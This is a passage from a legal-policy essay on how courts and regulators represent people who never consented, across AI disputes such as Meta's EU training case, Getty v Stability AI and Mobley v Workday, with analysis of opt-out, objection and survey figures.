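A right to leave protects a dissenting member well when her choice mainly affects herself. The Hamburg employees had something like this right, since each could decide whether to use ChatGPT, and a performer has it when she decides whether to license her voice. A vote would add little protection in either case and might let the majority take the choice away.

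Licensing a voice also affects other people, however. The sound-alikes in the Fortnite dispute could not protect themselves by leaving, because they had no agreement to withdraw from and the work would have gone to the software whether or not they stayed in the union. Voting would not have helped them much either, because a handful of voice actors cannot outvote 160,000 members. They were protected because union officers chose to take up their cause, and under *Huffman* the officers were largely free not to.

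Employees who like a tool have no vote on it under the French works council system and no right to keep it. They can vote out the council, but the next election may be years away. They usually lose the tool only temporarily. A consultation normally lasts one month, or two when the council appoints an expert, and management may then introduce the tool even if the council objects. The wait was longer at Infopro, where the judge ruled in July and the experts did not start until late September. An American union can restrict a tool for the whole life of a contract, so its ballot matters more and low turnout is more worrying.

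An employee's right to refuse the chatbot gives her little protection if managers consider usage data in her annual review or compare her with colleagues who accepted it. She is unlikely to get a promise on her own that they won't. A union or works council can ask for a written rule that refusing the software will not count against anyone, and such a rule would barely affect colleagues who like the software.

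## Acting for people who never agreed: Meta in Europe, Stability AI in England, complaints in Australia

Staff can vote out a French works council that takes away a useful tool, but European consumers have no such vote over the associations that sue technology companies on their behalf. Most of the people these associations act for are not members and may never hear of the case. Lawmakers accepted this because someone who loses a little privacy to a social network, like a customer who loses $30, has little reason to sue alone.

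### What European law asks of the representative

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2020/1828* (2020) requires every member state to let approved bodies sue companies that break consumer law. A body that wants to sue in other countries must be a non-profit that has worked publicly for consumers for at least 12 months and is independent of anyone with a business interest in the case. A company can challenge a body that does not meet these conditions, but none of them concerns what consumers want.

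The body can seek an injunction without any consumer having said they want to be represented, and without proving that anyone suffered a loss. But in claims for money, consumers must have a chance to say whether they want to be represented and bound by the result, and each country decides whether they do so by opting in or opting out. Germany requires them to sign a register, while the Netherlands includes its residents unless they opt out. Anyone who lives outside the country where the court sits must opt in.

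American law draws a similar line between injunctions and money, but a person who stays silent risks less in Europe. An absent member of an American injunctive class is bound if the class loses, whereas a European consumer is not a party to the association's suit and can still claim money herself after an injunction. But if the association wins, the order also covers the company's conduct toward her, whether or not she objected to that conduct.

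She also has fewer ways to disagree than an American class member. In the recitals, the explanatory notes before the articles, the European Union rules out any interference by individual consumers in the body's procedural decisions. A country may let consumers refuse to be bound by a settlement of a money claim, but in an injunction case they have no equivalent of the American objector.

These rules rest on the idea that the body protects the "general interest of consumers", which does not depend on how many consumers agree with the body. This rights-based view of representation works well if the company has plainly broken the law. It is harder to defend if the law requires the judge to weigh people's interests against the company's, as European privacy law often does.

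### Privacy law and the AI Act

Article 80 of that privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has its own rules on representation. The first paragraph lets a person authorise a non-profit organisation to complain, sue or claim compensation on her behalf. The second lets each country also allow such organisations to act without anyone's authorisation, though not to claim compensation.

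Germany already allowed its consumer associations to bring cases for people who had not asked them to, but Meta disputed their right to do so. The national federation of these associations had sued the company over the way it presented other firms' free games on Facebook. In April 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, sided with the federation. According to its *Consumer protection associations may bring representative actions against infringements of personal data* (2022), an association can sue without a mandate and without identifying a specific person whose rights the company has violated.

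The European Commission's *Article 110* page shows that the AI Act is now also among the laws that approved bodies can enforce under the Directive. The Act bans AI systems that use manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. An association that believed a companion chatbot did this could ask a court to stop it without consulting the users, even if thousands of them had signed a petition to keep the chatbot, as GPT-4o's users did.

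### Meta's training plan and the order the association wanted

On 14 April 2025 Meta announced that from 27 May it would train its AI models on the public posts, photos and comments of adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe. In an email, which PPC Land (2025) reproduces in a translation of a later ruling, Meta told users that this covered everything they had shared publicly "since you created your account". Users could object by filling in a form.

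Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association for North Rhine-Westphalia, asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne on 12 May for an urgent order. The GDPR forbids companies to process personal data without a legal basis, such as consent. Meta relied on another basis, "legitimate interest", which lets a company process data without asking if it has a lawful purpose and needs the data for it, unless the interests of the people affected outweigh its own.

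The association asked the judges only to stop Meta from training on users' posts on the basis of legitimate interest. If it had won, Meta could still have trained on the posts of anyone who consented. A user who was happy to contribute would only have had to spend a few seconds agreeing. The dispute was therefore about whether users should have to opt in or opt out, as it had been over Google Books.

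But users who were willing to let Meta use their posts also had an interest in whether other people agreed. Meta wanted European posts partly so that its assistant would understand local habits and ways of speaking, and posts from a few enthusiasts might not have been enough. A user in Cologne could have consented and still ended up with an assistant that knew little about the city.

### How the Cologne judges weighed the interests

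The judges refused the order on 23 May, a day after the hearing. They accepted that the association could sue on users' behalf, then applied the test for legitimate interest. They found Meta's purpose lawful because a commercial aim can qualify. The association had suggested training on anonymised or artificial data, or only on the messages people send to Meta's AI, but the judges saw no reliable alternative in urgent proceedings and found the training necessary.

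Balancing Meta's interests against those of its users was harder. The posts were already public and search engines could find them, which weighed in Meta's favour. But the judges recognised that a model may reproduce personal details from its training data, and that Meta could remove them afterwards only to a limited extent.

They then held that users should have expected this use of anything they posted after 26 June 2024, the date Meta had first planned to start. They found no such expectation for older posts, because for a long time most people knew nothing about AI training. Facebook opened to the general public in 2006, so the older posts presumably made up most of the material.

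For those posts, the judges therefore relied mainly on the right to object. A user could make her posts private or fill in the objection form, which the judges found worked and was easy to use. They thought about six weeks' notice was enough. They admitted that an ordinary user could hardly judge the technical questions behind the choice, but said that anyone in doubt was free to object.

In Meta's favour, the judges called its interest very significant and pointed to the EU's stated aim of leading the world in trustworthy AI. They gave little weight to the argument that Meta's users would benefit, because they thought the AI served mainly commercial purposes. Contented users therefore hardly counted in the balancing, even though Meta won.

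### People who could not object

An objection protects only the account holder. If a friend posts a photograph of a woman without a Facebook account, she cannot keep it out of the training data unless the friend objects. Schools, nurseries and companies could not object for their own pages, so a parent could only ask the school to take down a class photograph. The judges acknowledged both gaps but thought the effect on these people was rather slight, because Meta had taken other precautions, such as removing some identifying details.

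The judges treated sensitive information in a similar way. The GDPR generally bans processing data about matters such as health and religion, and they were sure that Meta's training data would contain some. Relying on a 2019 European ruling about search engines, they held that the ban would apply to other people's data in the posts only once the person concerned asked for its removal. As a result, a ban meant to protect everyone protected only people who knew enough to complain. The judges said the question might have to go to the EU's highest court in full proceedings.

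This is the weakest part of the judgment. The right to object is a reasonable answer to the association's claim on behalf of account holders who received Meta's email, because they can decide for themselves, but not on behalf of people who appear in the background of a stranger's photograph. Those people have no practical way to act alone, so an association that can sue without a mandate is most useful to them.

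Critics outside the court also doubted that the form was as effective as the judges believed. The Norwegian Consumer Council complained in a letter to Meta (Forbrukerrådet, 2025) that the 27 May deadline limited a right the GDPR grants "at any time". The Hamburg Data Protection Commissioner's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) told users that they could still object after training began. But a late objection stops only future use. Meta told the Cologne judges that it would leave late objectors' data out of later training, so that the information would fade from its models.

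In *AI hot mess*, a commentary on the case, law professor Pesch (2025) criticises the judges for relying on informal statements by a Meta manager and on a one-page press release. Ireland's data protection regulator, which supervises Meta in the EU, had issued the release the night before the hearing. Citing two people who attended, one on the association's side and the other an independent observer, Pesch also reports that the judges reversed the opinions they had given at the hearing. She concedes that Meta, by announcing its plan and offering a form, gave users more control than its rivals had.

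### After Cologne

The Hamburg regulator had said at the hearing that he would try to stop Meta in Germany, but he dropped the plan on 27 May to keep the European position consistent. Meta began training the same day. The ruling ended only the urgent case. PwC Deutschland's *Verwendung personenbezogener Daten zum KI-Training verstößt laut OLG Köln nicht gegen DMA* (2025) explains that there was no further appeal and that it was up to the association to start full proceedings.

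Stichting Onderzoek Marktinformatie (SOMI), a Dutch foundation, tried again in the German state of Schleswig-Holstein. It applied on 27 June, a month after the training had begun, and the judges rejected the application on 12 August because the matter was no longer urgent, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Germany*. Opponents had about six weeks before 27 May to prepare a case on a new question of law, and after that they were too late for an urgent order.

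The dispute resumed in October 2026, when Meta introduced new terms on collecting users' data for AI. *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* (Cole, 2026) reports that people in the EU and the UK could object to certain uses "for now". *Norwegian media sue Meta over plans to use their journalism for AI* (Euronews, 2026) reports that Norwegian media organisations went to court themselves that month. Companies could not use the 2025 objection form, but a publisher can hire a lawyer and has its own copyright claim.

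### The 7 percent who said they wanted it

In August 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb, which had threatened Meta with a class action that May, published a survey of 1,000 Meta users in Germany that it had commissioned from the Gallup Institute. According to noyb (2025), 7 percent wanted Meta to use their personal data for AI training, including 10 percent of men and 4 percent of women.

With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error on the 7 percent is under two percentage points, provided the sample was as representative as noyb says. The wording of the question matters more. Gallup asked people whether they wanted Meta to have their data, and plenty of people would put up with that without wanting it, so the other 93 percent cannot all count as opponents. Google's survey of authors, by contrast, had described the service and asked whether they approved. Each sponsor got a figure that suited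 it, although one would also expect a low figure like noyb's when a company offers people nothing specific in return for their data.

Like Google's survey, noyb's did not ask respondents what remedy they wanted. Some might have been satisfied with Meta's form, and others only if Meta deleted the trained models.

noyb presented the 7 percent as evidence about reasonable expectations, which the GDPR tells judges to consider. But a person can expect something she does not want, as anyone who has sat through advertisements knows. The survey's figures on awareness bear more directly on the law. About 27 percent of respondents had not heard of Meta's plan at all. Only 40 percent of Instagram users remembered the notification in the app, and only 39 percent of Facebook users remembered the email. Among respondents aged 16 to 30, 21 percent remembered Meta informing them, compared with 48 percent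 of those over 60.

Some people may have received Meta's email and forgotten it, so these figures probably understate how many people Meta reached. They still weaken the Cologne reasoning, because the judges treated the right to object as making up for the missing expectation and assumed that the average user had learned of it. noyb claimed that 68.5 million people in the EU had never heard of the change, but it got that number by applying a rounded German figure to all of Meta's 274 million or more EU users, and awareness may well differ between countries.

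noyb calculated that damages of €500 per user would come to about €137 billion. If German opinion were typical, an action on that scale would concern some 19 million people who wanted Meta to use their data. In Germany they could simply not sign the register. In an opt-out country, residents among them would be claimants until they said otherwise.

### How the Dutch test support

The Netherlands addresses this problem most explicitly. Since January 2020, a foundation that sues for damages there has had to show that it is sufficiently representative, considering the people who support it and the size of the claims. The legislature set no minimum number, so judges had to decide what counted as proof.

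The question came up in a suit against Oracle and Salesforce, two American software companies. A foundation called The Privacy Collective accused them of using cookies to build profiles of internet users and sell access to them for advertising. It claimed to act for nearly everyone in the country who used the internet, about ten million people. It offered roughly 75,000 clicks on a button on its website as evidence of support.

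In December 2021 the Amsterdam District Court refused to count the clicks as support and threw out the case. Visitors had pressed the button after reading a short description and had left no contact details. The foundation could not show who they were or whether the companies had tracked them, and it could not ask them anything later. Under this approach, a supporter had to be someone the foundation could reach.

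The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the decision in June 2024 and let the case continue. It read the requirement more generously and accepted that the foundation had enough support. A strict rule about names and addresses would have been awkward in this suit, since the foundation was accusing the companies of collecting too much personal information.

The two courts were addressing different concerns. The appeal ruling makes sense if the test is meant to stop a lawyer and an investor from inventing a case that nobody wants, because 75,000 clicks are fair evidence that some people want it. But if the test is meant to make the foundation answerable to the people it represents, the district court had the better argument, because a foundation that cannot contact its supporters cannot ask them whether to accept a settlement.

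Neither approach measures opposition. The clicks amounted to less than one percent of the people represented, and the website had no button for people who wanted to keep personalised advertising. A Dutch judge who finds a foundation representative therefore knows that the suit has some supporters but doesn't know whether they outnumber its opponents. The right to opt out protects opponents. Residents can use it after the judge has chosen the lead foundation, and again if there is a settlement.

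### England: the same interest, without a right to leave

English courts have allowed representative claims for centuries, under a rule that is now a few lines in the Civil Procedure Rules. One person may sue for everyone who has "the same interest" in the claim, and Cooley's *Class Dismissed?* notes that the judgment binds all of them. The rule has none of Rule 23's procedures. The claimant does not need the court's permission to begin, and members have no automatic right to notice or to opt out. A judge can, however, bar someone from acting as a representative.

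*Lloyd v Google* (2021) tested the limits of the rule. In 2011 and 2012, Google bypassed the Safari browser's privacy settings and tracked iPhone users for advertising without their consent. Richard Lloyd, a former director of the consumer organisation Which?, sued on behalf of more than four million of them in England and Wales. He proposed the same sum for each person, which at £750 would have totalled about £3 billion.

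Richard Lloyd sued Google on behalf of four million people. Mark Warby, the first judge to consider the claim, refused to let it proceed in 2018, calling it "officious litigation" on behalf of people who had not authorised it and had shown no interest in a remedy. The Court of Appeal disagreed in 2019, and Google appealed to the UK Supreme Court.

Lord Leggatt, writing for a unanimous court, did not require any member to agree to the claim or even to know of it. He explained "the same interest" by its purpose, which is to ensure the representative can be relied on to protect everyone in the class. He distinguished interests that merely differ from interests that conflict. One person cannot make an argument for the whole class if it would help some members and damage the position of others, but the differences do not matter if it would leave the others no worse off.

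His example of a conflict came from *Emerald Supplies v British Airways* (2010), in which flower importers tried to sue on behalf of all buyers of air freight whose price a cartel had raised. Some buyers had absorbed the increase and others had passed it on to their customers, so a defence that hurt one group would help the other. The Eleventh Circuit saw a similar problem among the American drug wholesalers, but the English version is narrower because it depends on whether members' legal arguments conflict, not on whether some members profited.

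Under Lord Leggatt's definition, an iPhone user who did not mind the tracking, or who liked seeing relevant advertisements, would have had no conflict with Lloyd, because a ruling that Google broke the law would not have weakened her legal position. Her opinion would have mattered only if it had led her to agree to the tracking, which would have given her a different case.

Lloyd still lost his claim for damages. The Supreme Court held that a breach of the data protection law then in force did not by itself entitle anyone to compensation. Each person had to show what Google had done with her data and what harm had followed, and Lloyd had tried to avoid proving either. Lord Leggatt suggested a two-stage approach, in which a representative would first ask for a declaration that the company had broken the law, and individuals could then bring their own claims for damages. The second stage would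 be opt-in, so a contented person would not claim. He also recognised that few investors would pay for the first stage, because it produces no money.

Privacy campaigners have no easier route in Britain. The Directive does not apply there because the country left the EU, and in 2021 the government decided not to let organisations bring data protection claims without people's authorisation. A British counterpart of the Cologne association would need authorisation from each person it claimed to represent.

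### Getty's 50,000 photographers

The English rule came up in a generative AI case when Getty Images sued Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty, which licenses photographs to publishers and advertisers, accused Stability of copying millions of them to train the system. Many belonged to photographers who had given Getty an exclusive licence. When an owner and an exclusive licensee could both sue, English law generally requires both to take part. Getty could not practically bring in about 50,000 photographers, so one of them, the American company Thomas M. Barwick Inc., claimed to represent the rest.

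Barwick defined the class as the owners whose copyright Stability had infringed. According to McCormick and Patel's *RepresentAItive Actions?* (2025), Stability replied that nobody could tell who belonged without deciding, for each photographer, whether Stability had used her work, whether that infringed her copyright and whether she was owed damages. The High Court agreed in January 2025. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith noted that there was no definitive list of the works used for training. The Global Legal Post's *Blow for Getty Images after UK judge removes class representative* quotes her as seeing no basis for finding that "any particular person qualifies as a member".

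This was a fail-safe class, like the one a California judge struck out three months later in the Google Gemini case. Stability knew more than anyone about what it had used. That gives an AI company a reason to keep poor records, or at least not to volunteer good ones.

The ruling did not depend on what the photographers wanted. Some of them presumably used image generators, and some may have welcomed the fees that Getty pays contributors when it trains its own AI on their pictures. Under Lord Leggatt's test, their opinions would have been irrelevant unless they had given permission. A more practical worry for them would have been losing the case, because a defeat can bind people who never wanted to sue.

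The High Court rejected Getty's copyright infringement claim on 4 November 2025, according to *Getty Image Loses Copyright Infringement Claim Against Stability AI* (Keeling, 2025). The loss would have bound everyone whose pictures Stability had used if the court had allowed Barwick to represent them all, but it would have bound nobody under the fail-safe definition Barwick actually proposed.

### Complaints in Australia

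Australia has a cheaper route that starts with a regulator instead of a court. Under the Privacy Act 1988, a person can complain to the Information Commissioner that an organisation has interfered with her privacy. If the same conduct may have affected other people, she can complain on their behalf too. The complainant must be one of the people affected, so a campaign group whose own privacy was not interfered with cannot bring the complaint, although it can help someone who does. Such a group can also ask the Commissioner to investigate, as the consumer group CHOICE did in 2022 over face recognition in large stores.

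The class members' complaints must be against the same organisation, arise from similar or related circumstances and raise a substantial common question. The complainant must describe the class, but need not name its members or say how many there are. The Act expressly allows her to lodge the complaint without their consent and, unlike the Dutch rules, does not require her to show that anyone supports her.

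A class member can withdraw by writing to the Commissioner. She may do this at any time if the complainant never obtained her consent, but if she did consent, she must withdraw before the Commissioner begins an inquiry. This is fair, since a person who agreed has less reason to withdraw partway through. She cannot lodge her own complaint about the matter until she leaves the class.

If the complainant cannot represent the members adequately, any of them can ask the Commissioner to substitute another member. The Commissioner can also stop a complaint from continuing as a representative one if it is inappropriate or if the complainant brought it in bad faith.

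All this helps only people who know about the complaint. The Commissioner may order that members be notified but does not have to at the start, so a person can be represented, and barred from complaining herself, without knowing it. The consequences are milder than in an American damages class, because the process is mainly an investigation by a public official and a member can still leave once she finds out.

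Class members who stay silent can still miss out on compensation. In February 2014 Australia's immigration department accidentally published personal details of 9,251 people in detention, and one of them complained on behalf of all. In January 2021 the Commissioner found that the department had broken the law and awarded compensation to the 1,297 members who had sent in statements or evidence about their losses. The other 86 percent of the class received nothing. Some may not have wanted to take part, but many had been deported or had moved, and others were probably afraid of the department.

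A member who is content with the practice also cannot keep it by withdrawing from the complaint, because the Commissioner can declare that the organisation must not repeat the conduct toward anyone. In September 2024 a Meta executive confirmed to a Senate inquiry that the company had trained its AI on Australian adults' public posts going back to 2007, and that Australians had no objection form like the one it had offered Europeans. If one Australian Facebook user complained on behalf of the rest, any of them could withdraw from the complaint by letter, but that would not remove their posts from the training data.

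## What opt-out, opt-in and objection figures show

If 50 Australians withdrew from such a complaint, that number would not show whether the millions who stayed in wanted Meta to stop or had never heard of the case. American judges face the same problem when a class action settles, and they usually treat a small number of opt-outs and objections as a point in the settlement's favor.

### What researchers have counted

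The best-known early count is in *The Role of Opt-Outs and Objectors in Class Action Litigation* (2004), by law professors Theodore Eisenberg and Geoffrey Miller, which used court decisions from 1993 to 2003. On average, fewer than 1 percent of class members opted out and about 1 percent objected. In consumer cases, fewer than 0.2 percent opted out. Lawyers still quote these figures, although the data date from a period when notices came mostly by post. These averages can also mislead, because a few small cases with many angry members can raise them considerably.

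The best later source is *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019), a staff report by the US Federal Trade Commission. The agency ordered seven settlement administrators to hand over data on their largest consumer cases, mainly from 2013 to 2015. Of the 149 usable settlements, 124 required at least some class members to file a claim to get paid.

Among the 116 settlements with a usable claims rate, the median share of notice recipients who filed a claim was 9 percent. The average weighted by number of recipients was only 4 percent, because the largest cases had low rates. Opt-outs were far rarer, with a median of 12 per settlement and a median rate of 0.01 percent, or one person in 10,000. Only a tenth of the settlements had an opt-out rate above 0.17 percent. At least half of the 82 settlements with data on objections had none, and the weighted average was three objections per million notices.

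The 9 percent is close to the median claims rate of 8 percent that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reported in 2015 for 105 settlements over financial products. Earlier data were sparse. The law firm Mayer Brown found 40 settlements in a sample of class actions from 2009 but could obtain participation rates for only six. Those rates ranged from 0.000006 percent to 98.72 percent.

Newer figures come mostly from shareholder suits. Cornerstone Research's *Opt-Outs in Securities Class Action Settlements* examined 2,061 settlements from 1996 to mid-2022 and found at least one opt-out in 115 of them, about 6 percent. The D&O Diary (2023), a blog on corporate liability, describes the study and says that opt-outs are becoming more common. The 6 percent counts settlements regardless of how many investors left each one, so it can't be compared with the FTC's count of people.

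Shareholder cases help explain why people leave a class. According to *The Negotiation Class*, a Texas Law Review article, large claimants who opt out presumably do so because they think their claims are worth more outside the class, not because they want the defendant left alone. Many authors left the Anthropic settlement for the same reason.

### The AI cases beside the usual rates

The table compares the FTC's sample with the settlements over Google Books, Facebook, Anthropic and Clearview. The percentages use different denominators, which are listed in the second column.

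| Settlement | Denominator | Opt-outs | Objections | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC sample, weighted average | People who received a notice | 0.01% | 0.0003% | 4% |
| Google Books, rejected in 2011 | 1.26 million notices | About 6,800 (0.54%) | About 500 submissions, mostly objections (0.04%) | No figure |
| Facebook, 2021 | About 6.9 million people | 109 (0.0016%) | 3, from four people (0.00006%) | 22% |
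| Anthropic, 2026, by person | 506,194 people whose notices did not come back | 350 (0.07%) | 54 objections or comments (0.01%) | No figure |
| Anthropic, 2026, by book | 482,460 works | 1,802 (0.37%) | No figure | 91.3% |
| Clearview, set aside in 2026 | Unknown number of people | 1,008 | 16 | 65,000 to 125,000 expected |

The two Anthropic rows describe the same 350 requests. They come to 0.07 percent of the people and 0.37 percent of the books because the authors and publishers who opted out had rights in about five books each, on average. Both percentages are accurate, so a lawyer could cite the first to make opposition look small or the second to make it look large.

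The FTC's figures also support Judge Chin's view that an extremely high number of class members opted out of the Google Books settlement. In nine-tenths of the FTC's settlements, the opt-out rate was no more than about a third as high, though the Google Books rate would have looked ordinary against the older study's average for all kinds of cases. Facebook's rate was about a sixth of the FTC's average, but its users had less to gain by opting out than authors who could each ask a jury for up to $150,000 a book.

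### Why a low opt-out rate fits almost any opinion

Before a member appears in the count of opt-outs, she has to want to leave, read the notice and then actually send in the form. A simple model multiplies the three:

opt-out rate = share who want out × share who read the notice × share of those who act

Suppose half of a class reads the notice, and 1 percent of the readers who want to leave opt out. If 40 percent of the members want to leave, the opt-out rate is 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.01, or 0.2 percent. If 80 percent want to leave, it is 0.4 percent. In a class of a million, that is 2,000 requests in the first case and 4,000 in the second. Most judges would call both numbers small, even though 80 percent of the second class wants to leave.

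The opt-out rate can also be used to estimate how many class members want out. In the ten FTC cases with data on email, people opened about 14 percent of the notices. Assuming that the same share of a class reads the notice and that 0.01 percent opts out, which is the typical rate, about 7 percent of the class wants out if one in a hundred of the readers who want out acts, and about 71 percent if only one in a thousand does. Nobody has measured how many act, so the typical rate is consistent with a class in which few people want out and with one in which most do.

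Judges often receive good evidence that notices arrived, but this doesn't show that people read them. In the FTC's data, administrators could not deliver about 15 percent of the emails, and recipients opened only 17 percent of the rest. People who read a notice may still not understand it. When the FTC showed sample emails to an online panel, only 38 percent of respondents recognised from the inbox that the message concerned a settlement or refund, and 49 percent did after seeing the whole email. The panel consisted of volunteers, and the FTC warned against applying its percentages to the whole country, but people who sign up to answer questions about emails probably read them more carefully than most.

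People also ignore things that plainly benefit them. In settlements that posted a cheque to every member, recipients cashed only 55 percent of the cheques, but that doesn't mean the others disapproved of the money.

The model is crude because it assumes that people who want to opt out are as likely to read the notice as everyone else. An author who follows AI news is surely more likely to open a letter about AI than one who doesn't. The model also groups together people who want to opt out for opposite reasons.

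At least as many members want to leave as have opted out, not counting those who signed something they did not understand, as some of ClaimsHero's authors may have done. A high opt-out rate is therefore informative even though a low rate is not. Likewise, the judge in the Illinois disability case learned something important from the 2,500 written objections, but would have learned almost nothing from 25.

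### Money gives contented members a reason to claim

A settlement that pays everyone makes it even harder to learn what members think. A Facebook user who liked photo tagging had as much reason to file a claim as one who hated it, because she could take the money and turn the feature back on.

Suppose half of a class reads the notice, and a fifth of those readers file a claim whatever they think of the product. The claims rate is 10 percent whether 40 percent or 80 percent of the class likes the product. If everyone who likes the product instead refuses the money on principle, the rate falls to 6 percent in the first case and 2 percent in the second. But the FTC found average claims rates of about 6 percent for settlements that mainly used postcards and 3 percent for those that mainly used email, so a judge could not easily tell whether a low rate came from principled refusal or a poor choice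 of notice method.

The FTC did not find that larger payments brought more claims, after accounting for differences in the notices. The researchers were surprised and suspected that many people never learned how much they could get, since about a third of the notices gave no estimate. Claim rates varied much more with how easy it was to claim and how often members were contacted. Postcards with a detachable claim form had an average rate of 10 percent, against 5 percent for postcards without one. Settlements that contacted members at least twice averaged 9 percent, compared with 4 percent for a single attempt. These comparisons were not experiments, so some of the differences may come from companies that knew their customers better.

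The Anthropic case shows how much a claims rate can depend on when it is measured. The share of books claimed rose from about 54 percent to 91.3 percent in the weeks around the deadline, after the administrator sent reminder postcards. Authors and publishers can hardly have changed their minds about piracy in four weeks. One objector had told the judge that the claims rate did not bode well for participation, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California cited the later figure in reply. That figure settled his point about participation, but it did not show how many claimants were glad that somebody had sued.

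### Mobley v. Workday: members who must join

A lawsuit over AI hiring tools shows the opposite default. Workday sells software that employers use to receive and sort job applications. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and was rejected every time. He sued Workday, alleging that its AI discriminates by race, age and disability. Four other applicants over 40 joined him on the age claim.

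Federal age discrimination law uses the opt-in rule from wage law, and the people who join form what lawyers call a collective. In the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (16 May 2025), Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley to invite others to join. The test at this stage is lenient because the only consequence is that people learn about the case. Workday can ask the judge to break up the collective once both sides have gathered evidence.

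The collective covers applicants aged 40 and over whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend, if the employer received that result or the software rejected them automatically. It excludes applicants the AI recommended, at least for that job. The Illinois case similarly came to exclude families who wanted to keep the institutions, but it did so at their own request rather than because of a computer's result.

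The line is hard to draw. One Workday tool rates the match between an applicant's skills and a job as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", and Lin left the parties to work out which ratings count as a recommendation. The same applicant may also be rated strong for one job and low for another.

Workday argued that applicants who had received interviews or job offers through its platform did not belong in the case. Judge Lin disagreed, because the injury Mobley alleged was having to compete on unequal terms, which can happen even to applicants who sometimes succeed. She also found it did not matter at this stage that the software might have no discriminatory effect at some employers, because the plaintiffs could try to prove its overall effect with statistics. An older applicant who had done fairly well with Workday could therefore join the case, but only by opting in.

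Joining the suit took some effort. Under the Northern District of California's *Order re Opt-In Plan* (2025), an applicant filled in an online form listing the employers she had applied to. An outside administrator then checked whether any of them had used the AI features. If any had, she was warned that those employers would learn her name, and she could then file her consent. Someone still looking for work might well support the suit but decide not to risk joining.

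The judge also decided that the plaintiffs had to pay for social media advertisements to tell people about the case and could not send the notice through Workday's platform, which every eligible person had used. The deadline to join was 7 March 2026, according to a press release on the radio station KCCR's website.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that more than 15,000 people joined the collective against Workday. In 2025, Workday had told Judge Lin that its customers rejected 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period and that the notice might invite hundreds of millions of people to sue. She replied that this estimate ignored the limits on the collective. Nobody knows how many applicants were eligible. The people who joined would be about 1.5 percent of 1 million eligible applicants, or about 0.015 percent of 100 million.

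It would be absurd to conclude that at least 98 percent of older applicants were happy with Workday's software because they did not join the case, but that conclusion would follow if a judge interpreted silence here as judges often do in opt-out cases. For the same reasons, it is unsafe to treat the silence of Facebook's users as approval of their settlement. Joining is better evidence about the 15,000 people who did so, because each of them took several steps, but we can infer very little from it about everyone else.

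The default also greatly changes the size of the group. The plaintiffs have asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability claims as well. Workday says these classes would include millions of applicants, and under the usual class action rules they would include people who did nothing. The same software would then have 15,000 opponents in one part of the lawsuit and millions in another, even though no applicant's views had changed.

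Applicants also know much less about the product than authors or Facebook users do. In a motion of 10 November 2026, Workday argued that there is no evidence that its AI ever scored most of the 15,000. It also said the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Lin will hear these arguments on 9 March 2027. If they are right, an applicant usually cannot tell whether the software hurt her, helped her or played no part, and she would be guessing if asked whether she wants to keep it.

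An opt-in rule does not protect satisfied applicants from the effects of an injunction, which the plaintiffs also want in order to stop the alleged discrimination. If Lin ordered Workday to switch a feature off, the order would affect people who never joined the case, including qualified older applicants whom the feature had recommended. They would keep their own legal claims but lose the recommendation. An order to remove the bias and keep the feature would be fairer to them, if Workday could do it.

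Lin has since ruled that the age discrimination law covers job applicants as well as employees, according to the trade publication HR Dive. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal that issue before trial.

### Why judges still count silence as approval

Federal judges in California must consider how class members reacted to a settlement, along with factors such as the strength of the case and the cost of continuing it. In the Anthropic case, Judge Martínez-Olguín described the reaction as "overwhelmingly favorable", citing the claims rate and the small numbers of opt-outs and objections. A federal judge in Los Angeles went further in 2004, writing in a case against the satellite television company DirecTV that a lack of objections creates a strong presumption in a settlement's favour.

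There are decent reasons for this. The judge has to decide only whether the terms are fair, not whether members like the product or wanted a lawsuit. A very bad deal tends to attract opponents, particularly when some members have large claims or an organisation to speak for them. Members have also had a chance to opt out, and due process requires no more than that. If judges required most members of a large class to actively support a settlement, they could approve hardly any, even good ones.

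Class members rarely voice support for a settlement, just as they rarely voice opposition. Martínez-Olguín mentioned three who had written in favour of the Anthropic settlement. Counting only the class members who spoke up would have given her roughly fifty against and three in favour, a worse guide than the one she used.

Other judges have been more cautious about treating silence as support. In 1995 the Third Circuit set aside a settlement that offered owners of General Motors pickup trucks a coupon towards another vehicle. More than 6,000 of about 5.7 million owners had objected, and the trial judge took that small share as a sign of support. The appeals judges replied that class members may stay silent because they have little information or little at stake. The coupons were a good reason for suspicion, since they were worth almost nothing to an owner who had no plans to buy another truck.

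The cautious view is better, at least when a judge wants to know about more than the settlement amount. A judge should worry when there are many more opt-outs and objections than in similar cases that used a similar notice. If the numbers are not unusually high, the settlement may be fair, but users who like the product may still be unhappy about losing it. Martínez-Olguín did not rely on the numbers alone, and the Anthropic settlement took no product away, so the same reasoning would give much weaker support to an order withdrawing a product.

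### What a properly sampled survey would add

A survey can directly measure the share of class members who want out, which the opt-out rate does not show, however large the class. The pollster contacts members, so they can say they disagree without finding a form, meeting a deadline or giving up any money. If everyone answered, a random sample of 100 people would be enough to distinguish the class in which 40 percent want out from the one in which 80 percent do, since the margin of error would be about ten points.

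Most people do not answer surveys, however, so surveys also leave most preferences unknown. Google's pollsters tried to reach about 15,000 authors, and 880 replied, of whom 58 percent approved of scanning. Without any assumption about those who did not reply, the share of the whole group who approved could be from about 3 percent to 98 percent. If 80 percent had replied and the same proportion of them had approved, the range would be 46 to 66 percent. Getting that many replies takes repeated calls and usually some payment.

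Pollsters have better ways of dealing with nonresponse than a court using an opt-out form. They can call back a random sample of the people who did not answer to see whether their views differ, and check whether respondents resemble the whole group in age or occupation. They can also ask about the lawsuit and the remedy, which Google's pollsters did not do.

A random sample requires a list to draw from. The Anthropic administrator had a list with working addresses for about half a million people. Clearview had no list, so a survey of its class would have had to start from the general public. In *Mobley*, the best list is the data on Workday's platform, and the two sides disputed who could use it.

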